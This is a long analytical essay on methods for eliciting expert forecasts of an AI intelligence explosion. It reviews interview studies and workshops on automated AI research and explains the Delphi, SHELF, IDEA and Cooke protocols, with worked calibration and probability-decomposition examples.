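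Participants largely agreed on the first steps. Seventeen described AI that becomes very good at coding, then takes on parts of research with people setting the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Participants disagreed about whether the route to that last stage is already clear. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later article about the interviews, reports that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected present trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers.

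One scientist at a leading company argued that a model that is very good at coding is already most of the way to doing machine-learning research. The scientist said that one threshold on the way is whether a model can judge and rank its own answers, after which human time no longer limits progress. A professor saw no obstacle either. He described much of AI research as an enormous search through the settings that govern how a model trains and runs. A machine with enough computing power, he said, could run that search continuously and use the results to improve itself.

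The doubters mostly saw research ideas as the obstacle. Fifteen participants, including some believers, distinguished carrying out research from deciding what is worth trying, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical of their data. Even experts with decades of experience can't reliably tell in advance which ideas will matter, so nobody has reliable labels to train a model on. Two others thought that AI would produce ideas easily and that the hard part would be weeding out the bad ones.

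These reasons lead to different tests. A researcher at a large technology company would take the explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. The PhD student would be impressed by an AI that proposed a new way of refining trained models and showed that it worked at large scale. The scientist who stressed coding watched METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with 50% success. The scientist guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away and assumed one doubling every four months, which puts it in spring 2027. A survey that asked only for the date of "an intelligence explosion" would not have recorded any of these tests.

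### Why laboratories and universities disagree

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw no major obstacles. Academics' views varied more, and several did see major obstacles. The two groups also differed in how much they had thought about recursive self-improvement. Everyone at a leading company said they regularly discussed it at work, with encouragement from leadership, while a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

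Academics attributed their caution to the field's record of broken promises and to a culture in which, as one professor put it, anyone who isn't criticizing doesn't know enough. Raising the subject could also make a person look like a crank. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Some company researchers conceded that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs there.

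How far an outsider should move towards the laboratories' view depends on which of these explanations is right. Company researchers' opinion deserves extra weight if they expect more because they have seen more, but not if they expect more because believers join AI companies or because their employers benefit from excitement. The four people who had left a leading company had seen progress from inside, and their views on the path were mixed. This is weak evidence that inside knowledge doesn't settle the matter, but four people are very few, and those who leave may have been less convinced to begin with.

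The split is also only partial. At most five of the 25 did not include automated research among the most severe risks, so at least four of the nine academics did. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work was also an academic.

### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson took a different approach in March 2024, for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They told five current or former employees of leading AI companies to assume that AI had automated AI research, rather than asking whether it would. In this scenario, each employee had 30 digital copies, each as able as the original and 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. The computing power for experiments kept growing only at its recent rate.

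The interviewers first asked how long a past project the researcher knew well, one that had taken at least a month, would have taken in this imagined company. They then asked how long it would take to make the progress in AI as a whole that would normally take 3, 10 and 30 years. Not everyone answered for those periods.

| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time needed in the scenario | Speed-up |
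| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3, 10 and 30 years | 2, 4–5 and 10 years | 1.5, 2–2.5 and 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 and 10 years | 0.3 and 3–4 years | 10 and 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 and 10 years | 1 and 1–2 years | 3 and 5–10 times |

Forethought summarises these answers as a pace 2 to 20 times faster, although the first researcher's three-year answer falls below that range. Even the highest figure is far smaller than a 900-fold increase in labour. Most of the five gave the same reason, that experiments take time to run on a limited number of chips. One said that experiments were already waiting for computing power.

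The answers for different periods are more revealing than the range, because they show whether each researcher expected progress to speed up or slow down once automation had begun. Researcher 4 thought that the first three years' worth would take about a third of a year, but that the next seven would take roughly three more. The pace drops from 10 times normal to between two and three times. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and the next seven to take at most one more, so the pace rises from 3 times normal to at least 7. In Yudkowsky's terms, these two disagree about whether returns hold up as the system reinvests them. (Researcher 4 stressed that the estimates were very uncertain, and the interviewers left open whether the copies would themselves improve, so the two may have imagined different things.)

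The interviewers also asked how extra labour might make up for the shortage of chips, and the five disagreed widely. One thought that allocating staff and chips better could make a project 10 to 100 times faster, while another thought it would be only 5% faster. Running more small-scale experiments was a popular idea, but one researcher warned that some techniques only work in large models, so small tests would miss them.

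### Starting from the working day

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each on behalf of Epoch AI. He first asked about their daily tasks, then which of those tasks AI might take over within five years, and what would follow if an AI could pass two tests. One test was to replace a component of a language model and measure the effect. The other was to find a timing bug in code that runs on graphics chips.

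Two of the eight participants expected that within five years AI would write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. All eight thought that coding and debugging would be easier to automate than forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They spent most of their time on engineering and little on coming up with hypotheses, though the hypothesis decided whether a project was worth doing. AI could therefore take over most of a researcher's hours without automating that step.

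The question about the tests revealed doubts that a forecast of AI abilities would have missed. Six of the eight participants thought that an AI able to pass at least one test would speed up AI research a good deal, but the two most pessimistic doubted it. One of them argued that researchers understand a new method by writing it themselves, since they have to make every decision and can later trace what went wrong. Owen points out that these two may have expected the same AI abilities as everyone else and simply thought them less useful. If so, a better coding model would not change their minds, but a measured gain in finished research might. Anthropic's experience suggests that the distinction between ability and usefulness matters. According to Field, the company reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, but says that this probably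 doesn't make them eight times as productive.

Each set of questions suits a different part of the problem. Owen's participants could speak from experience about their tasks, but he learned little about what happens once AI improves itself because he focused on existing work and a five-year horizon. Leibowich and colleagues asked directly about that stage and got numbers for it, but learned nothing about how likely it is. The 2025 interviews covered the most topics, including company behaviour and government, but produced hardly any figures for speed.

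### Four pictures of AI research

In a workshop, experts can question each other. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held one behind closed doors for a day and a half in July 2025, with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe how participants repeatedly talked past each other because they had different pictures of how AI research works. The report sets out four:

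- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the work. The gain in productivity is perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold. This assumes that faster progress soon removes whatever AI still finds hard.
- **Fizzle.** AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next one, and capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** Some parts of the work resist automation and hold back the whole. The name comes from a rule in computing. If AI did 90% of the work in no time and people did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research could go at most ten times faster.
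- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that only people can make. Progress may be very fast, but people stay at the centre of it.

Suppose a company announces that AI does 90% of the tasks its researchers did two years ago. The announcement fits all four pictures. Someone with the explosion picture would expect the last 10% to follow shortly. A believer in Amdahl's law would say that AI took the tasks that were easy to describe and check, and that the rest are different in kind. On the expanding-pie view, the list of tasks is out of date because researchers now spend their days on work that didn't exist two years ago. Someone who expects a fizzle would ask whether the models got any better as a result.

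Apparent failures are just as ambiguous. When Toner and colleagues wrote, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. One side saw this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while the other attributed it to poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Participants still broadly agreed that one is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it.

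### Evidence worth collecting

The report still recommends gathering evidence, and lists three kinds of indicators: tests of broad abilities, tests of specific research skills, and information from inside the companies. The tests can give early warning, but their tasks are tidier than real work. Information from the companies reflects real work, but it arrives later and the companies may not want to share it.

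The workshop's organisers judged three indicators both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of the tasks AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. They thought three others were valuable but harder to track: how well AI handles messy tasks with unclear goals, whether it can learn new skills on the job, and the size and sophistication of the tasks companies hand over to it. They knew of no benchmark for the highest levels of research, such as choosing a direction for a whole programme. Data on those levels may appear only shortly before full automation.

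The list includes watching whether human researchers keep moving on to new tasks that AI can't do. This item has neither mark, but it deserves more attention than it got because it would help distinguish the expanding pie from the explosion, which can look identical on a chart of progress. In a fizzle, the share of automated work would rise without a matching rise in the pace of improvement.

Policy writers have already used the workshop. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers 23 recommendations to the American government. Khan also helped write the CSET report. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* draws on CSET's findings to propose that companies disclose, among other things, how far they have automated their own research.

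Workshops sometimes end in agreement. For *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) brought 20 experts together for two days. The group generally agreed on how automated research could become dangerous, on two warning thresholds and on four recommendations. Experts can agree on precautions without agreeing on how likely the danger is. But a shared text doesn't show who gave way or how strongly the others felt. Toner and colleagues report what "some" participants believed without giving counts, so a reader can't tell whether a view had two supporters or twenty.

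### How much weight the answers can bear

The 25 interviewees were not a random sample, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be compatible with anything from about 61% to 91% of AI researchers. Counts of reasons are weaker evidence still, because people in an open interview mention what occurs to them instead of all answering the same item, as they would in a survey. Six participants raised the concentration of power, but this doesn't mean the other 19 dismissed it.

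Field and colleagues tried to find dissenters and asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. But snowball sampling tends to stay within circles of people who know each other. Some of the contacts came through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI alignment researchers with mentors, and whose members are more likely than most to worry about advanced AI. The literature search was similarly skewed because it would miss researchers who think the intelligence explosion is too silly to write about. Leibowich and colleagues, who recruited through their own networks, acknowledge that their five interviewees best represent people who expect fast progress.

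Interviews are a good way to show that even a well-defined group can hold more varied views than its reputation suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the interviewer held 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected.

Questions can also influence the answers. In the 2025 interviews, participants first described the future in their own words. The interviewer then asked about *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, and summarised it for anyone who had not read it. The next questions mentioned a "positive feedback loop" and then an intelligence explosion. So the scenario probably had little influence on the 17 accounts of AI moving from coding to research, but the answers about an explosion came after a vivid example of one. An interviewer could test for this influence by giving half the participants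 an account of slow progress instead.

Leibowich and colleagues steered their interviewees more strongly, because the interviews were entirely about their scenario. Whenever a researcher named a bottleneck, the script had the interviewer ask whether abundant labour could get round it, but it included no matching challenge to claims of large gains. Some interviewees pushed back anyway. One said that real AI systems would be much better than people at some things and worse at others, not the same people running 30 times as fast. Such objections are among the most useful results, and a form with space for only three numbers would have missed them. The numbers are easier to quote, though. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports the range of two to 20 as an estimate from "interviews with AI researchers", in a sentence that mentions neither the five interviewees nor the 900-fold labour.

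Coding the responses also requires judgement. Field and colleagues acknowledge that one person devised the codes and that they did not measure whether a second coder would have agreed. The usual measure of agreement between coders is Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two coders each label 20 of 25 participants "very worried" and agree on 21 of the 25, or 84%. If they had assigned the same number of labels at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time on average. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

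The paper's figures show why a second coder would have helped. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the most capable research systems for internal use. In Claude's classification, ten of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this, six had mixed views and four expected public release. Even if all six mixed answers counted as "internal", the total would be 16. Perhaps the two counts measure slightly different things, but the paper doesn't explain the gap. Summaries can also depart from the findings. Field writes in his article that the interviewees don't disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is possible, but the paper records two participants who clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve it.

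Readers can't settle such questions by going back to the interviews, because the researchers promised to keep participants anonymous and to delete the transcripts when the project ended. The promise probably made people franker. One participant said that academics feared losing funding if they talked about these ideas, and another said that the FBI would raid a company that kept such a system to itself. Field reports that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a public statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". This makes it more believable that his interviewees meant what they told him, though the signers were self-selected too. In 2027, anyone can check the scientist's forecast of five more doublings, but readers won't know whose track record it belongs to.

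## Structured elicitation: Delphi, SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

A structured elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for getting both numbers and reasons from a small group of experts, whereas surveys collect mostly numbers and interviews mostly reasons. Analysts have used such protocols to study nuclear accidents, volcanoes and the spread of Asian carp in Lake Erie. The four best-known protocols differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and how their answers are combined.

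### Four ways for expert estimates to go wrong

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan (2019) describes testing it on about 180 people who attended his training courses. He asked them how likely it was that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had given their religion as Muslim in the 2011 census, and how likely it was that more than 2 million had. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities for both.

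Overconfidence here means giving ranges that are too narrow. In some experiments, ranges that people were 95% sure of contained the true value only 65% of the time. People may be overconfident partly because they have no clear sense of the difference between 95% and 99%. O'Hagan asked trainees to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow and to give an upper limit for the journey time. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were almost certain of.

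Meetings add two more problems. One loud or senior person can dominate, so others keep what they know to themselves. In groupthink, members stick to ideas everyone will accept, and the group becomes more certain than its evidence justifies.

### Delphi: anonymous rounds

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the Delphi method in 1963. The organiser sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then sends back an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

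Anonymity protects against dominance, because a junior researcher can contradict a professor without either knowing it. Experts write their first answers alone, which keeps them from anchoring on other people's numbers. Later rounds weaken this protection, since everyone has seen how the group answered. An expert who moves towards the middle may have read a good argument or may dislike being the odd one out, and the numbers would look the same either way.

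Traditional Delphi studies ask for estimates or ratings. The European Food Safety Authority adapted the method to collect whole probability distributions, but its first attempt failed. The experts' answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the emailed instructions.

### SHELF: what an impartial observer would believe

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, four to eight experts meet for a discussion that a trained facilitator leads. O'Hagan's example is a workshop from 2014, in which five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people over 85 in the United Kingdom would change by 2035. The procedure has six steps:

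1. The organisers send round a dossier of the evidence and train the experts in making probability judgements. The dossier keeps older or duller evidence in view, because people otherwise rely on whatever comes to mind most easily.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside this range. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range. Starting with the extremes counters overconfidence.
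3. Each expert gives a median, then the two quartiles, which with the median divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. The facilitator never suggests a number, since it could become an anchor.
4. The facilitator reveals all the answers and asks for the reasons behind the differences. She brings in quiet members and interrupts dominant ones, and she doesn't let an argument gain weight because two people repeat it.
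5. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" might believe after seeing the answers and hearing the discussion. The facilitator now picks three values and asks how likely the observer would think it that the truth lies above or below each. If she asked for a median again, the experts would probably haggle over a compromise between their earlier ones.
6. The facilitator fits a smooth curve to these probabilities and shows the experts what it implies. If it is much narrower than the spread of their private answers, and nothing in the discussion explains why, she suspects groupthink and challenges them.

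The 2014 workshop shows why the records matter. The group gave a 20% chance that the rate of illness would rise by more than 4%, although only one expert had privately put the chance below 25%. The facilitator questioned the group's figure and the experts defended it, but nobody wrote down their reasons, so readers can't judge them.

O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, groups have always agreed on the fictional observer's distribution. He still expects the experts to leave the room with different beliefs. Because the distribution is the observer's, they can give a joint answer without claiming to share one view.

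### IDEA: two private estimates with a discussion between them

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of the Australian government's need for better judgements about biosecurity, and it combines Delphi's private answers with discussion among the experts. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends a varied group of 10 to 20 people, because age, experience and publications are poor predictors of who will judge well.

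First the experts investigate the question and make a private estimate. They then see a graph of everyone's answers under code names and discuss why they differ. The facilitator checks whether they understood the question the same way and asks what could make the true value very high or very low, but she does not ask them to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, so nobody has to give in to a dominant colleague in public. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

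To estimate a quantity, each expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Experts give the extremes first so that they don't anchor on their best guess. The stated confidence must be at least 50%, and the analyst then widens or narrows each range to a common confidence level. This method reduces overconfidence more than asking directly for, say, an 80% range.

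Suppose an expert thinks a takeoff would last between 6 and 48 months, with a best guess of 18, and is 60% sure of that range. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 18 − 12 × 80/60 = 2 months and the upper end 18 + 30 × 80/60 = 58 months. The expert can object to the new range in the second round.

For the probability of a single event, such as an intelligence explosion by 2035, experts using IDEA give only the lowest plausible probability, the highest and their best guess. IDEA leaves out the fourth question, how sure they are, because people find that hard to answer about a probability.

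In one of the guide's examples, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on a reef. All but one participant gave 0.50 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

### Cooke's classical model: testing the experts first

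In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts do not discuss their answers, and their influence depends on how well they do on a test. Alongside the real questions, they answer at least ten seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give three quantiles, the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

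Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch between the expected and actual shares as

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share for bin i and sᵢ is the actual share. (An empty bin adds nothing.) The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

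Suppose two experts, Clara and Dan, each answer ten seed questions.

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | D | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Clara | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Dan | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Clara's D is 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89. This gives her a score of 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would require half a true value in each outer bin. Dan was 90% sure of each of his ranges, but eight of the ten true values fell outside them.

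Ten questions are enough to detect overconfidence as extreme as Dan's, but they are much worse at detecting milder cases. If two true values fall below an expert's 90% ranges and two fall above, the ranges contain only six of the ten, yet the expert still scores 0.10.

Calibration alone would favour people who give enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores information, the degree to which an expert narrows down the possibilities. With a uniform background scale, the score for one question is

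Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that bin i covers. The scale runs slightly beyond the lowest and highest values in play, and the analyst averages the scores over all questions. Suppose the scale is always 0 to 100. Clara gives quantiles of 20, 50 and 80, so her bins cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of it, and her information score is 0.23. Dan gives 40, 50 and 60 and scores 1.15. The formula rewards his narrow ranges whether or not they are right.

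An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Clara's weight is about 0.19 and Dan's is about 0.000006, so her answers to the real questions count about 30,000 times as much as his. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, chosen so that the weighted group scores best on the seed questions.

Cooke's model gives overconfident experts less weight instead of trying to talk them out of their overconfidence. The weights depend on how well experts answer, not on how famous they are. The experts don't confer, which avoids groupthink but also means they can't learn from each other or discover that they read a question differently. O'Hagan adds that people judge 5% and 95% quantiles badly, as his taxi experiment suggests, and he prefers quartiles.

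### Evidence that the protocols help

The Australian Department of Defence combined IDEA with Cooke's model to estimate losses of an aircraft it had never flown. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues scored nine of the experts on 14 seed questions. In the first round, the typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for five of the 14 (36%). When the analysts combined all nine experts' distributions with equal weight, the group's 90% ranges contained 13 (93%) but were about twice as wide.

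After the discussion, eight of the nine experts gave better ranges, which typically contained two or three more true values. But six of the nine still scored below 0.05 on calibration. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did well. Weighting the experts by performance narrowed the group's first-round ranges by 8 to 18% of the scale without excluding any more true values.

These gains from weighting are less impressive than they look, because Hemming and colleagues used the same 14 questions to set the weights and to test them, which favors the weights. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues) reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of 78 applications of Cooke's model, but that figure has the same problem.

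A fairer test is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets the weights with some of the seed questions and tests them on the rest. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in a small set of studies and found no reliable advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected to this procedure, and in 2017 he and Abigail Colson used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights in 33 studies and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good.

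On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted groups were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration was only about three quarters as good. The combined score doesn't show this trade-off. It may suit a planner who needs a usable central range, but may not suit someone worried about an intelligence explosion, because narrower ranges are most harmful when the danger lies in the tail.

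Cross-validation also can't show whether good answers to seed questions lead to good answers to the real ones. O'Hagan makes this point about the whole literature and concludes that nobody can say which protocol is best. A proper comparison would need many real experts, randomly assigned to protocols, and many questions in their own field whose answers later became known. The evidence for pooling several people's private estimates is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of weighting them. Hemming and colleagues re-analysed 13 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef by 58 experts in eight groups. The groups' simple averages often beat the typical member. Performance weights could improve on those averages, but there was no guarantee in advance that they would.

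### Ice sheets as a test case

Nobody has observed a great ice sheet collapse, and computer models differ on how fast one could. Cooke lists a 2013 elicitation on ice sheets among the 33 applications. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Cooke, published a larger one in 2019, *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment*. In workshops in the United States and Britain, 22 experts estimated how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level.

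For 2°C of warming, the experts' combined median for sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100 was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5°C, the median was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. When Bamber and colleagues added water from smaller glaciers and the expansion of warmer seas, the 90% range for the hotter case included a total rise of more than 2 metres. By 2200, there was a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres.

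Asking the experts only for a best guess would have produced the 51 cm figure and missed the possibility that matters most to anyone building a sea wall. The protocol also did not create false agreement. Bamber and colleagues concluded that the experts' uncertainty had grown since the UN climate panel's previous assessment, even though models and measurements had improved.

Like the ice-sheet case, an intelligence explosion has no precedent, a disputed mechanism and a long tail. But glaciologists all mean the same thing by a centimetre of sea level, and satellites already measure ice loss. Seed questions can therefore be about the same ice sheets that may later collapse. The measurements will also show, decades before 2100, whether the forecasts are on track.

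### Delphi and IDEA on AI risk

The largest Delphi study of AI risk ran from September to November 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

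The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if nobody took extra precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% when they assumed practical, affordable precautions. That category comes closest to an intelligence explosion because its definition includes skill at developing AI. But it also covers deception, weapons and hacking, so we can infer little about takeoff from this figure.

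The response format may have raised these numbers. O'Hagan says that people who divide probability among categories tend to spread it too evenly. When he split the bottom category of a question about Chinese Olympic medals in two, its average share rose from 7.7% to 10.4%. An even spread over five levels of harm would put 20% on catastrophe. The experts did distinguish between risks, so this tendency can't fully explain their answers. Saeri and colleagues also note that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts. They found that the panel still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and suggest that other methods may resolve disagreements that Delphi could not.

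IDEA studies have concentrated on computer crime. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how much AI would help a criminal group create malware. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five increasingly difficult hacking exercises, they then asked what the chance would be if that exercise were the hardest the AI could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per exercise, with 7.5 to read and estimate, 5 to discuss and 2.5 to revise.

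The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises. They come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered everything, and the analysts excluded two of those for misreading the question. Some participants also felt pushed towards higher answers because the exercises kept getting harder, which is a form of anchoring.

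The experts worked in two separate groups, and on the second-hardest exercise, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the groups further apart. A single average would hide this, but the raw answers show it. The three experts in one group went from 55%, 40% and 60% to 60%, 55% and 60%, while the two in the other went from 35% and 32% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. The first group thought that solving hard exercises showed real skill, while the second thought that real attacks are too messy for such exercises to reveal much. If Murray and colleagues had convened only one group, they would have found far more agreement, and their result would have depended on which group they chose.

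Larger risk models quickly use up the experts' time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one model of ransomware attacks requires 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. Hemming and colleagues recommend at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) saves some time by focusing discussion on the estimates experts disagree about most.

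Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that few people understand both AI development and its risks, and that elicitation is expensive. Some wanted to test whether language models could stand in for human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines this idea and cites an earlier experiment in which models' scenario ratings correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards. Simulated experts would make a panel cheaper, but the past cases would still be missing.

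None of these studies asked about takeoff, and nobody seems to have published a Delphi, SHELF, IDEA or Cooke study that did.

### Seed questions for an event without precedent

An organiser who wanted to fill that gap with Cooke's model could ask how many months would pass between a company's first superhuman AI researcher and the point at which AI had made ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. The obvious seed questions would be about scores on next year's benchmarks. The results would arrive soon, and most experts could not look them up in advance. In the Australian study, by contrast, Hemming and colleagues had to exclude 11 of 20 experts because they had seen at least one answer or already knew its source.

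But experts' skill at forecasting benchmarks may be no guide to how well they judge a feedback loop. Suppose Clara expects returns to AI research to stay high once AI does all the work, and a colleague expects them to collapse. Both forecast the next twelve months by extending the same trend lines, so they give the same quantiles and get the same scores and weights. Yet Clara expects a takeoff of six months and her colleague expects one of twenty years. The scores don't reflect this difference because the two theories lead to different predictions only for a stage that AI has not reached.

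Benchmarks also tend to rise together, which distorts the scores. Suppose AI improves a little faster than Clara expected, and all ten results land between her 50% and 95% values. Her D would be 16 and her calibration score about 0.001, because the formula counts one modest error about the general pace as ten separate errors. An organiser could reduce this problem by mixing in questions about chip prices, company revenues and the results of unpublished experiments.

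Employees of AI companies are also hard to score, because they may have already seen the next model's results. A high score on questions about those results would then reflect access rather than judgement. But excluding these employees would mean losing the people with the most direct evidence.

Better seed questions would concern parts of the loop. Experts could estimate how much faster a research team finished its projects with AI tools, or how much its progress slowed when it had fewer chips, and the company could then disclose the results. These questions would test experts' understanding of the limits on AI research, which Cooke's formulas would otherwise not score. But they would still concern a process that people direct, and an expert could understand that process very well and still be wrong about what happens when people no longer take part.

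Seed questions can at least show whether AI experts are as overconfident as the Australian engineers before the organiser relies on their 90% ranges for takeoff. If they are, she can ask them to widen those ranges, or give less weight to people whose ranges on the seed questions often miss the correct answer.

SHELF needs no seed questions, but O'Hagan advises against inviting people who hold their opinions too firmly, which could exclude some of the best-known voices on both sides of this debate. The last step, fitting a curve to the group's judgment, can also mislead. If half the group expects a takeoff of about six months and half expects about twenty years, an impartial observer should treat these as two separate possibilities. A standard curve with a single peak could put the median near three years, which nobody in the group thinks likely.

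## Breaking the question into parts and finding the points of disagreement

Experts who disagree about takeoff often disagree about something narrower, such as whether a shortage of chips would slow AI research. Decomposition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones, estimating each and combining the answers. It can help two people find where their reasoning diverges, but the result depends heavily on how they divide the question.

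### A chain of four steps

Imagine an expert who thinks that an intelligence explosion by some deadline requires four things. AI must automate AI research, and she gives this a probability of 0.7. If it does, returns to research effort must stay high (0.5). If both of these hold, computing power must not hold the loop back (0.5). If all three hold, growth must last long enough to take AI far beyond human ability (0.6). Her probability of an explosion is then

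0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

Each number after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If she forgets this and estimates how likely the last three steps are in general, she might enter 0.35, 0.35 and 0.4, and the answer drops to 3.4%. Her 0.35 for high returns already allows for the 30% chance that AI never automates research, so multiplying it by 0.7 counts that chance twice. The later steps have the same double counting. Success at one step also tends to go with success at the next, since AI that keeps finding good research ideas would probably also find ways to get more out of each chip.

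Small changes add up too. If she raises all four of her original numbers by 0.1, the result is 20%, and if she lowers them by 0.1, it is 4.8%. Hardly anyone can tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance on questions like these, so 10.5% is a rough figure. The chain is more useful for comparing people's views. If a colleague agrees with her on everything except computing power, which he puts at 0.1, his answer is 2.1%, and they know that computing power is what they should discuss.

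### Too many steps or too many paths

Longer chains of steps give lower final probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten steps ends up at 35%, and someone who is 80% sure of each ends up at 11%. People rarely give a step 99%, even when that is justified, so a sceptic can make almost any forecast look improbable by adding steps.

A chain also describes only one route. The expert's chain stops if computing power holds the loop back, but Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI could also improve chip designs and chip factories. Her numbers imply a 17.5% chance that AI automates research and returns stay high but chips run short. If AI overcame the shortage in a fifth of those cases, and the probability that growth then lasted long enough were still 0.6, this second route would add 2.1 percentage points and bring her total to 12.6%.

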